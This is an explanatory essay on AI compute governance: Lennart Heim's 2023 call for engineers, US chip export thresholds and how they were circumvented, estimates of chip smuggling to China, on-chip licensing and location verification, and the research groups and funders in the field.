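# Compute governance research: the case for technical people, the growth of the field and its gaps in 2026

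## Heim's 2023 case for more technical people

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to steer how people develop and use AI. "Compute" means both the hardware that AI needs and the amount of calculation it performs. The most important chips are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Heim's public guide, *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, sorts the field by what a government or company might do with such hardware: monitor who has it, restrict access to it, or promote access, for example by paying for university researchers to use it.

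The guide's author, Lennart Heim, is a computer engineer who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in 2023. In June of that year, he argued on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the field badly needed more people with an engineering background (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). The host, Robert Wiblin, agreed with much of the argument but doubted parts of it.

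### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Algorithms, data and compute are the three main inputs to training an AI model. Heim's first reason for focusing on compute is that the other two are easy to copy. An algorithm is ultimately code, and anyone who obtains it can duplicate it with two keystrokes. Data is bulkier but can also be copied, and anyone can download public data such as Wikipedia. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can refuse to sell or lend it, and while one user is running it at full capacity, nobody else can use it. Economists call these properties excludability and rivalry.

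Compute is also easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how many FLOP each can do per second, can work out the largest model the company could have trained in a given time. Data and algorithms are harder to measure. A dataset's size can be given in gigabytes, but there is no agreed way to measure how much better a gigabyte of Wikipedia is than a gigabyte of Reddit.

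The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated, so a regulator would have to deal with only a handful of firms in about four countries. Only the Dutch firm ASML made the machines that manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had, by Heim's estimate, about 90% of the market for making those chips, and Nvidia designed many of them. Heim said that chips being physical and countable is a fundamental feature, while the industry's concentration is a "state of affairs" that could change.

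Heim's case depends on compute mattering to what AI can do. His evidence was that the compute used to train leading models had been doubling every six months, and that models trained with more compute had reliably been more capable. He conceded that compute governance would stop working if somebody found a way to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on a smartphone. He also called compute a blunt tool, since chips are in phones and light bulbs as well as AI data centres. But he estimated that the chips he wanted to govern made up less than 1% of all chips, and thought a rule could single them out.

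### An engineer finds an empty field

Heim had studied electrical engineering and expected AI to be important, but the only contribution he could see for a hardware engineer was to build better AI chips. He thought that was a bad idea, so he dropped the matter. Later he saw an OpenAI chart showing that the compute used for training was rising exponentially. He looked for people studying the consequences and found almost nobody. At first he concluded that he must be wrong, because surely somebody clever was already working on it.

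Heim tested the idea in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series that took him roughly 300 hours and that he described as a trial of his own interest and fit. The last part is an appendix of research questions he had scribbled down while working, which he introduced as ["not a research agenda or anything close to it"]. He asks whether developers could spread one training run across several data centres, why nobody had yet built chips for AI alone, and whether anyone could switch off hardware remotely. He starred the questions he thought more important. Some of the questions need somebody who knows how a chip works. Others need little more than a good dataset, though that was hard to get because developers rarely published how much compute they had used.

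The series had already urged more people to become AI hardware experts, or to work as machine learning engineers at organisations that took safety seriously, where they would help to deploy very large models. In 2023 Heim still wanted those engineers, but he now wanted some of them to work on governance instead of on models.

### Whom he asked for

When Wiblin asked which skills the field most needed, Heim named technical expertise, which he said was equally lacking in think tanks, governments and the governance teams of AI companies.

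Heim put people who understand how AI accelerators work at the top of his list. They would usually have a degree in electrical engineering, with a focus on computer engineering and chip design. He wanted them in the US government "right now, immediately", where they could help decide which chips export controls should cover. These controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Semiconductor specialists could also help by telling officials where a control would be effective, because they know which steps in making a chip are critical and which technology is coming next.

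He also wanted people who had trained large models. A policy for big training runs has to start from figures such as how many chips a run takes, how fast the connections between them must be, and how much power the cluster draws. Heim said that he needed these figures when he wrote policy and often could not get them.

Security engineers were needed to protect AI companies and data centres from intruders, and to protect governance researchers, who handled more and more confidential material. Their hardest job was to secure hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on or limit how people use it. As a warning, Heim cited Nvidia's attempt to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Mining reads a chip's memory in a distinctive pattern, and Nvidia wrote firmware that slowed the card when it detected that pattern. Then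 the company accidentally published a version without the limit, hackers stole some of its source code in 2022, and users eventually found a way round the limit. AI training would be harder to police, because it has no single pattern to look for and a determined user can vary the pattern.

Heim described a different problem for cryptographers. Suppose several companies or countries agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each would like evidence that the others are keeping to the agreement, but none wants to hand over its code. A "proof of learning" would let a developer show that it had trained a particular model with a particular amount of compute. But the same chips might have spent the rest of the year on a climate simulation or on a second, secret model, so the developer also needs to prove what it did not train. Heim called this an open research question.

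People whose skills matched none of these jobs could still be useful. A compiler engineer, who writes the software that turns code into instructions for a chip, would no longer write compilers, but could use their knowledge of the path from software to hardware to help improve chip export controls right away.

Heim thought it easier to learn the technology first and the policy second than the reverse. He said a technical degree teaches a way of solving problems that remains useful even when the specific knowledge does not apply. His main evidence was his own career. He had developed embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices, with little exposure to policy, and then picked up the rest. One career is weak evidence for a general rule, but the claim is plausible enough for questions about chip design.

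Much of Heim's own work was what he called "translation". He talked to the specialists "in the basements", worked out what their knowledge meant for governance, and took the result to policymakers. Colleagues also brought him proposals with a gap and asked whether some technical measure could fill it. Someone doing this job has to understand the specialists but doesn't have to be the best of them. The job also depends on having specialists to consult.

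### Why there were so few of them

Heim blamed the shortage largely on institutions. The subject had no established place in academia, where he was too technical for the international relations scholars and too political for the engineers. Mainstream think tanks had not taken it up as a field either. Governments would welcome engineers but had to compete with companies such as Google on working conditions. The TechCongress fellowship, which places technologists with members of the US Congress, was one way into government, but Heim had the impression that many fellows did not stay afterwards.

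Secrecy made things worse, because the people who knew how large training runs work were mostly at AI companies, under confidentiality agreements or at least expected to stay silent. When Heim finally asked around, he learned that others had looked into compute before him. Some had got stuck, while others had gone into government, where they worked on the problem and stopped communicating with the outside world. A newcomer who searched the public record would therefore find very little and might draw the same wrong conclusion Heim first drew.

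Wiblin said the gap was unsurprising. A couple of years earlier, at most a few dozen people worried about the long-term governance of AI, so it was unlikely that one of them both knew about chips and had the energy to start a new research agenda. But he added, and Heim agreed, that officials had probably been preparing the US chip restrictions for years, so there was more expertise in government than an outsider could see. On this view, the gap was in public work that looked five or ten years ahead.

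This is one practitioner's account, and Heim was recruiting when he gave it, inviting listeners to apply for GovAI's three-month fellowships. He did not say how many posts were unfilled. The more convincing evidence for his case comes from a piece of policy.

### Where to put the threshold

Heim said he liked to ask people where they would set the threshold, given a chip's specifications, if their goal was to slow down a race to build AI. To answer, they have to work out how the chip's specifications affect the speed of a training run, how that speed affects what a country's AI industry can achieve, and how that in turn affects its rivals' behavior.

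The United States had already given one answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence, which the government would usually refuse, to sell certain chips to China. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, cited China's use of advanced computing for its military and for surveillance. A chip fell under the rule if it met two conditions:

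- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its performance score was 4,800 or more, where the score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

The score multiplies speed by bit length because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. For a chip that handles several formats, the highest score counts.

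Heim explained that the rule included connection speed because a threshold based on performance alone would also have covered gaming cards and, if it stayed the same, a MacBook in about five years. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a fast connection was a decent sign that a chip belonged in a data centre. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100.

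Nvidia responded by keeping the A100's performance, cutting the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, and selling the result in China as the A800. This was enough to avoid the controls, which applied only to chips that met both conditions. Heim told Wiblin that the slower connection might make training 10% less efficient, or 30% "if you're really lucky", and that a buyer who believed in AI would pay the difference. He wanted a penalty of ten times or more. The flaw would also grow, since a company could raise a chip's performance without limit as long as the connection stayed below 600 gigabytes per second.

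In June 2023 Heim suggested lowering the connection threshold. Four months later the government dropped it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the new rule kept the old performance threshold and added a second measure, performance density, the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's alert, explains that the second measure is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each score below the limit. The bureau dealt with the gaming cards separately, through an exemption for consumer chips. Export Compliance Daily reported the limits for a lower tier of chips, whose sellers would have to notify the government first and wait up to 25 days for a decision.

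| Rule | Chips it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 or more, and connection of 600 GB/s or more | Licence |
| October 2023, upper tier | Score of 4,800 or more; or score of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence |
| October 2023, lower tier | Score from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92; or score of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification, then possibly a licence |

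The A800 had the A100's performance, so it now needed a licence. But the new test also had a gap. A chip with a score of 2,300 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2,300 ÷ 800, or about 2.9. The score is too low for the first condition in each tier and the density is too low for the second, so the seller needs neither a licence nor a notification. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, avoided both requirements in this way. The test no longer covered connections and had never covered memory speed, so a manufacturer could also give such a chip fast connections and fast memory.

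Two years earlier, Heim had seen why that matters. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that peak operations per second are a poor guide to real performance because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. He thought faster memory would yield more usable computing even if arithmetic got no faster. A threshold on arithmetic speed does not restrict that improvement.

The public comments on the 2022 rule also support the case for more technical people. Exporters complained that the rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and one asked whether the wording might cover the parts of a router. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a guide for practitioners but instead worked with its technical advisory committee to simplify the measure. The bureau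 was still adjusting the same entry in its control list in 2025, when its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected a change from the month before.

So choosing a threshold did require chip engineers, and the first threshold lasted a year. It is less clear that a shortage of engineers caused the trouble, since the bureau had technical advisers to call on. The connection threshold was also partly a compromise, meant to spare consumer products and the American companies that sell them, and knowledge about chips can't settle how much trade a government should give up.

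### Wiblin's doubts

Wiblin's main objection was that the approach might not last long enough to be worth much. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Wiblin asked when somebody would be able to do it for $100,000.

Heim estimated on the spot how long a thousandfold fall in cost would take. In computer vision, better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given result about once a year, and the amount of calculation a dollar bought had been doubling about every two years. Together these would halve the cost three times in two years. A thousandfold fall takes about ten halvings, or a little under seven years at that rate; Heim said seven to eight. Wiblin noted that people with $1 million or $10 million to spend could afford to train such models sooner, and concluded that restricting access to chips might work for five or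 ten years. After that, governments would have to control ordinary hardware far more heavily or accept that everybody could train them.

Heim disputed the speed because the figure for algorithms came from computer vision and might not hold for language models. He added that good ideas might become harder to find and that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He also pointed out that the large models of 2023 took up half a terabyte or more of memory, while a single accelerator held 40 to 80 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need many chips just to store the model. Memory was improving more slowly than arithmetic. His reading list cites an estimate that he summarises as performance doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years.

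In his other reply, Heim accepted that access would spread. When training becomes more efficient, small developers can reach capabilities that only the largest developers had before, but the largest developers also get more from their budgets and move further ahead. Heim called these the access effect and the performance effect. If the leaders are well regulated, society can use their stronger systems to defend itself against the weaker ones that are widely available. Whether this works depends on whether attack or defence is easier, which Heim did not claim to know. He claimed only that governing compute "buys us a couple of more years", and that it had to be combined with other policies.

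That concession affects whom to recruit. A student who began an electrical engineering degree in 2023 would graduate after much of Wiblin's window had passed. Wiblin himself concluded that people over 30 who already had the expertise were needed at that moment. Heim advised them to read, pick an open question, and try the work through a fellowship or sabbatical before committing.

Wiblin also suggested that technical skill was not enough, since the field seemed to want technical people who also understood policy or law, or were excellent communicators. "Ideally," Heim answered, though not all of these at once. People could learn the skills they lacked, as he had, and a team could cover one person's gaps. He added that lawyers and economists also had plenty to do in AI governance, and that he stressed engineering because it was his own background. His answer meets the objection only if such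 teams exist, and by his own account few institutions had a place for them.

Newcomers needed a written list of research questions to choose from. Heim said he had the questions in his head but struggled to find time to write them down, and that listeners should "hold me accountable" if he had not published them within two months of the episode, by late August 2023. His reading list, which he last updated properly that November and touched up in 2024, names two older documents by other people under "Research Questions", followed by his note "TODO: add updated doc". Research directions for the field were published in February 2024, about eight months after the episode, and Anka Reuel and colleagues produced a much longer list of technical problems later that year.

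## How the research groups grew, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 Heim could find almost nobody who studied compute for its effect on AI policy. Over the next few years five organisations took up the subject: Epoch AI, which gathers data on trends in AI; GovAI; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a younger think tank; and RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Several people worked for, or wrote with, more than one of these organisations.

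### Epoch AI measures the hardware

Heim was one of Epoch's founders. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which estimated how much computation went into training notable AI models. Developers seldom released that figure, so researchers had to reconstruct it. One way is to multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the length of the training run, and the fraction of top speed that the chips reached. A thousand chips that can each do 3 × 10^14 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% of top speed, perform about 3 × 10^23 operations. A developer may publish the first three numbers but often leaves out the last, and estimating it well requires knowing how training runs behave. The paper's main result was the six-month doubling time that Heim later quoted to Wiblin.

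Those estimates showed how much compute developers used, but not where the hardware was. In his reading list, *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim listed a 2014 study under the heading "Where's all the compute?" and added that he would like to see an updated one. Konstantin Pilz, who had helped with the list and written summaries for it, took up the question. In 2023 the two wrote a survey of the data centre industry, and Pilz was first author of a paper on the access and performance effects that Heim had described on the podcast. Two years later, at Georgetown University, Pilz led a much larger project with two Epoch researchers and Heim.

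Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Each system had to have chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. If a chip was not in Epoch's hardware data, the researchers judged whether it was suitable by looking for features such as fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. They searched company announcements, existing rankings and the web, then looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand.

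The growth figures come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year, so they contributed about equally. Hardware cost and power needs both doubled roughly every year. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power draw of 300 megawatts. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

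Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The missing systems affect the growth rates less than the country shares, because the largest machines attract publicity and the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. The country shares are reliable only if the missing capacity is distributed across countries much like the known capacity. The researchers believe that it is, but companies report very unevenly, and Google hardly publicises where it deploys its TPUs. A supercomputer's location also doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines from another country.

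### GovAI and the customers of cloud companies

A Chinese company that export controls stop from buying an advanced chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. Heim worked on this problem at GovAI, where he led the compute governance work, according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*. In 2023 he and Janet Egan proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* describes this as a "Know-Your-Customer" scheme for compute providers.

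The government would first set a threshold that only developers of the most advanced models would cross. A cloud company would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The main advantage over sales controls is that a cloud company can end access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a seller has little control over a chip that has already left the country. Somebody would have to keep adjusting the threshold as training became more efficient, and a customer might stay below it by splitting work between several accounts. Designing such a scheme takes knowledge of both training runs, to set the threshold, and financial regulation, to write the reporting duties.

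GovAI has since grown quickly. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and board members.

Little of this growth went into compute. GovAI named six main areas of research for 2025: risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulation of advanced models, and the governance of AI agents. Some of the work in these areas involved compute. One team forecast how many models would pass various training-compute thresholds by 2028, and Amelia Michael compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates. She found similar totals and concluded that an inherent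 cost advantage did not explain American companies' interest in the Emirates, though she called the estimates provisional because public data was sparse. This work is useful, but it requires knowledge of economics more than of chip design.

### IAPS and CNAS estimate the smuggling

IAPS and CNAS both published on chip smuggling in October 2023. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, by Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, came first, and Grunewald then built on it in a second paper with Tim Fist of CNAS. According to CNAS (2023), they estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they made a serious attempt. Journalists had by then found only small cases, with tens of chips at a time, so the estimate was based on the routes smugglers might take and the enforcement they would face.

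Grunewald and Fist revisited their estimate of chip smuggling after bigger smuggling cases came to light. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), they estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That median was about eleven times the one they had forecast less than two years earlier, in 2023, when they gave even odds that the 2024 number would exceed 12,500, assuming a concerted effort.

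The newer figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The authors gave each uncertain quantity a range, and a computer repeatedly drew a value from every range and calculated the result, producing a distribution of results. The authors modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, smugglers might set up shell companies in other countries, buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the second, they might set up real cloud companies in South-East Asia as a front, order chips in bulk and divert some of them.

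For the second route, Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten front companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They capped orders at 100,000 because larger ones attract news coverage. Under these assumptions, smugglers would obtain between 4,000 chips a year (1 × 10,000 × 0.4) and 990,000 (10 × 100,000 × 0.99). Because the range is so wide, the answer depends heavily on how likely each route is. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the front companies on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

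They also looked for evidence outside the model. On three Chinese online marketplaces they found 132 listings for controlled chips, with an implied total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although they called this data patchy and probably unreliable. The founder of a Chinese start-up had independently put the number of H100s in the country above 100,000, and news outlets had reported single orders worth more than $100 million. The researchers concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with their modelled range, which goes down to 10,000 and seems to reflect what they knew more accurately.

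Grunewald and Fist needed engineering knowledge most when they converted the number of smuggled chips into a share of China's computing power. They had to compare smuggled H100s with the H20s that Nvidia sold there legally, and comparing top speeds alone would have been misleading. They assumed that an H100 reaches 12% of its top arithmetic speed when running a finished model, while the H20, which has slower arithmetic but fast memory, reaches 80% of its own. On that basis, they estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 30% of the capacity China acquired in 2024 for running models, with a median of 6%, and between 1% and 40% of the capacity for training them, with a median of 10%.

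The paper's recommendations required skill in legal drafting as well. It included the text of a regulation, based on an existing rule for thermal cameras, that would require owners to report the serial numbers whenever more than 100 controlled chips abroad changed owner or location within three months. It also recommended that chip designers add location verification.

Later counts suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and found that they came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, a quarter of the compute that China had made or legally imported. Epoch warned that most of the allegations had not been tested in court. Its figure also reuses part of Grunewald and Fist's estimate, so the two are not fully independent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis,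 estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At the rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip used by Colossus, 1.5 gigawatts would supply a million chips, or fewer if many were newer models that draw more power.

### Licences inside the chip

A smuggled chip normally works as well as a legal one. In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed changing that with mechanisms built into the hardware. One of these is an operating licence, which the chip would check before running at full speed. In outline, it would work like this:

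1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and a secret key, and stores both in a small security module.
2. The owner asks a licensing body, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, for a licence for that chip.
3. The licensing body checks that the owner still meets the conditions of sale. It then signs a licence that names the chip and states how long, or for how much calculation, it is valid.
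4. The security module checks the signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip and has not run out.
5. With a valid licence, the chip runs at full speed. Without one, it slows down or stops.

A smuggler could use the chip until its licence ran out but would then have to ask for a new one. Much of the necessary technology already exists. iPhones use a similar check to refuse software that Apple has not approved. But an AI chip might have to withstand tampering by a government with a laboratory and plenty of time. It would also have to reject old or experimental firmware, even from the manufacturer, to avoid a repeat of Nvidia's failed limit on Ethereum mining.

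That month RAND published a paper on the same subject, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, including Heim. It explored whether the US government could exempt chips from export controls if they carried such protections, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build the protections in. The paper considers two designs. Under "offline licensing", the owner loads a licence for a set amount of processing, and the chip needs no internet connection. Under the "fixed set" design, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips chosen in advance, so a buyer could use it for modest jobs but could not combine thousands into a supercomputer. This design has the same purpose as the connection threshold in the 2022 export rule.

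These designs face broadly three kinds of attack. Signed firmware protects against changes to the firmware, tamper-resistant packaging and inspections protect against someone opening the chip and interfering with its circuits, and strict security at the licensing body protects against theft of the keys that sign the licences. Someone who breaks into one chip in a laboratory may have to repeat the work for every other chip, while a stolen signing key could unlock all of them. Work on these designs therefore needs specialists in hardware security, whose job Heim had called the hardest in that field.

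Heim moved from GovAI to RAND, where he led the compute research at the Technology and Security Policy Center (Just Security, *Lennart Heim*). The centre was part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. In March 2026, RAND appointed Matan Chorev, a specialist in national security and foreign policy, to run that division (RAND 2026). Heim has since left RAND and is now an independent researcher in Washington who still advises governments and AI companies.

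### Engineers, generalists and a small circle

The careers of seven researchers show how closely connected the groups are.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Lennart Heim | Epoch, GovAI, then RAND | Independent; adjunct fellow at GovAI |
| Konstantin Pilz | Helped with Heim's reading list | Georgetown University (2025) |
| Pablo Villalobos | Epoch | GovAI |
| Erich Grunewald | Software engineer | IAPS (2025) |
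| Tim Fist | Five years on AI chips and software | Institute for Progress; adjunct at CNAS (2025) |
| Michael Aird | Co-wrote the first IAPS smuggling report | Longview Philanthropy, a funder |
| Amelia Michael | White House economist, then GovAI | Center for Technology and Statecraft |

None of the seven worked for all five organisations. Heim worked at three of them, and Grunewald and Fist connect the other two. The groups also share data. Grunewald and Fist used Epoch's records as evidence that Chinese developers preferred American chips, since only two of 22 notable Chinese models in those records had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch later used their smuggling estimate in its own estimate. Sharing data saves a small field a lot of work, but an error in one group's data can easily pass into another's conclusions.

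Most of the people behind the best-known compute papers had technical training before they entered the field. Heim and Grunewald had both studied computer engineering. Fist had degrees in aerospace engineering and political science, and of the group he most resembles the recruit Heim asked for in 2023, someone from the chip industry who turned to policy. Michael's degree is in economics, according to her GovAI page, *Amelia Michael*, which lists her research focus as compute governance and national security. She has since moved to robotics policy.

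The field apparently attracted only a few engineers, and much of GovAI's expansion was in other subjects. This evidence comes from the biographies of prominent authors, and a full staff list might look different, but the published work fits the same pattern. Counting supercomputers and estimating smuggling takes people who understand hardware well enough to interpret it for others, which Heim called translation. Of the main projects, only on-chip licensing required people who could design or attack a chip.

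### Who pays, and for which questions

In 2025, GovAI received money from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also paid for the CNAS smuggling paper, so at least two of the five groups depend partly on the same funder.

One objection to this arrangement is that researchers who share funders and write mainly for officials in Washington will tend to ask the same questions. They may study how to keep chips out of China and neglect whether the controls do more good than harm, or what happens to countries with few chips. The smuggling paper gives this objection some support. Grunewald and Fist treat smuggling as a threat to American security from the title onwards, and all six of their recommendations are for US chip companies, federal agencies or Congress. The CNAS programme that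 published it aims to help policymakers "win and manage the great power competition with China".

CNAS replies that it keeps full editorial control over its work, takes no institutional position on policy, and names its donors every year. This answers a charge of interference, but a foundation can also shape a field by choosing which projects to support. The range of topics is a better defence. Heim's papers at GovAI include a proposal that a US national research programme give researchers access to pre-trained models, and a study of how countries might share the benefits of AI. GovAI also held a discussion in 2025 on whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. Much of the American focus also has an innocent explanation, since the most important chip controls are American laws that only American officials can change.

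The overlap between researchers and funders is harder to dismiss. Aird co-wrote the report that began the smuggling research. He now directs the AI programme at Longview, which funds GovAI, and GovAI lists him as an affiliate. A grant-maker with that background can judge compute proposals better than most, but he also comes from the same small circle as the applicants.

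## The technical problems listed in 2024 and progress on them

After Heim's podcast interview, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out eight research directions in a short appendix. Its 19 authors included Pilz, Egan and Girish Sastry, who worked at OpenAI.

About half of the directions concern politics and economics. Researchers could study whether strict rules would drive companies to laxer countries, how other countries will respond to the contest between the great powers, and how governments could encourage cloud companies to police their customers. They could also take up Wiblin's objection by studying what society should do with the time that compute governance provides.

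The other directions need engineers. One is to estimate how long developers can keep increasing the compute they use, since on the trends of the time, training a leading model would cost about 2.2% of American GDP in 2032. Verification is the most important direction for this field. An inspector who counts a company's chips may also see trade secrets, and the authors thought that, with existing techniques, monitoring the calculations themselves was "likely unacceptably intrusive" between countries. They wanted pilot studies like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

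A chip designer could learn from the appendix that verification mattered, but not which part of it to work on. A much more detailed list appeared that July.

### Eight problems and the people who could work on them

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines its subject as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can identify where governments need to act, for example by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can help governments choose between policies whose success depends on technical details. It can also add to their options by giving regulators a means of enforcement they lacked. Unlike AI safety research, it does not try to make the AI systems themselves safer.

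The paper sorts its problems into a grid. One side lists "targets", the parts of AI that a policy might act on: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other lists "capacities", the things a regulator or researcher might need to do. Four of these are assessment, access, verification and security. Two more, turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the whole industry, apply to all the targets. For example, the two problems under compute verification are checking where a chip is and what it calculated.

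Eight of the 32 problems in the grid concern compute. A guide for readers matches problems to seven professional backgrounds. It lists hardware engineering for all eight compute problems, so the table below shows only the other backgrounds.

| Problem | What researchers need to work out | Other matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cluster specifications | Which features make hardware suitable for AI | Machine learning theory |
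| Workload classification | Whether a job is training a model, running one, or neither | Machine learning theory, cryptography |
| Provision of compute | How to share public computers fairly and keep users to their stated purpose | Machine learning theory, cryptography, software engineering |
| Location verification | Where a chip is | Cryptography |
| Workload verification | Whether a claim about a calculation is true | Machine learning theory, cryptography, cybersecurity, software engineering |
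| Hardware mechanisms for security | Whether a chip can protect a calculation and vouch for it | Cryptography, cybersecurity, software engineering |
| Anti-tamper hardware | How to reveal or resist physical interference with a chip | None |
| Enforcement of usage limits | How to allow some uses of a chip and block others | Cryptography, cybersecurity |

Cryptography matches six of the eight and machine learning theory four. Applied machine learning matches none, and neither do mathematics and statistics.

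This fits Heim's list, since he put people who understand AI chips first and also asked for cryptographers. But the guide's counts measure relevance, not vacancies. One problem might need three engineers and another fifty, and some may already have all the people they can use. The counts also weight every match equally, though hardware engineers are central to anti-tamper hardware, while providing public compute depends mainly on raising the money, as Reuel and colleagues say. The guide is also not an independent check on Heim's view, since he co-wrote it, as did Fist and Aarne.

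The lack of any match for applied machine learning is the least convincing part. Heim wanted people who had trained large models, and anyone trying to recognise a training run from the outside would surely want their advice.

Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", the habit of relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. They describe many of the tools on their list as speculative, do not claim that anyone can build them, and say that solving every problem listed would not solve AI governance. By late 2026, progress on the two verification problems showed most clearly how much had proved possible.

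### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Once an exporter has shipped a chip, the US government has no reliable way to know where it goes. Satellite positioning seems the obvious answer, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rejects it. Researchers have built equipment that fakes GPS signals for about $200, and genuine signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. The paper recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message:

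1. A "landmark", a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which proves which chip is replying.
3. The landmark measures the time for the round trip and halves it.
4. It multiplies the result by the speed of the signal to get the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away at the vacuum speed, or 1,000 at the fibre speed. It may be much closer, because detours and the chip's own processing also take time. Each landmark's maximum distance defines a circle around it, and the chip must lie in the area where all the circles overlap.

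An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. This suits export controls well. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. A fast enough reply to a nearby landmark rules out a location in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, but it gives officials a reason to investigate. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that if the owner slows every reply, the possible area may grow to cover the whole globe, which is itself suspicious.

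The difficulty is choosing which speed to assume. The strict test assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, which no cheat can exceed, but internet traffic is slower and rarely takes the direct route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500 kilometres. Based on some experiments with real response times, the paper concluded that chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail the strict test, perhaps more than half the time. A verifier can allow for the usual delays in a region, but then an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip look nearer than it is. The claim that a chip can never look nearer than it is therefore holds only for the strict test.

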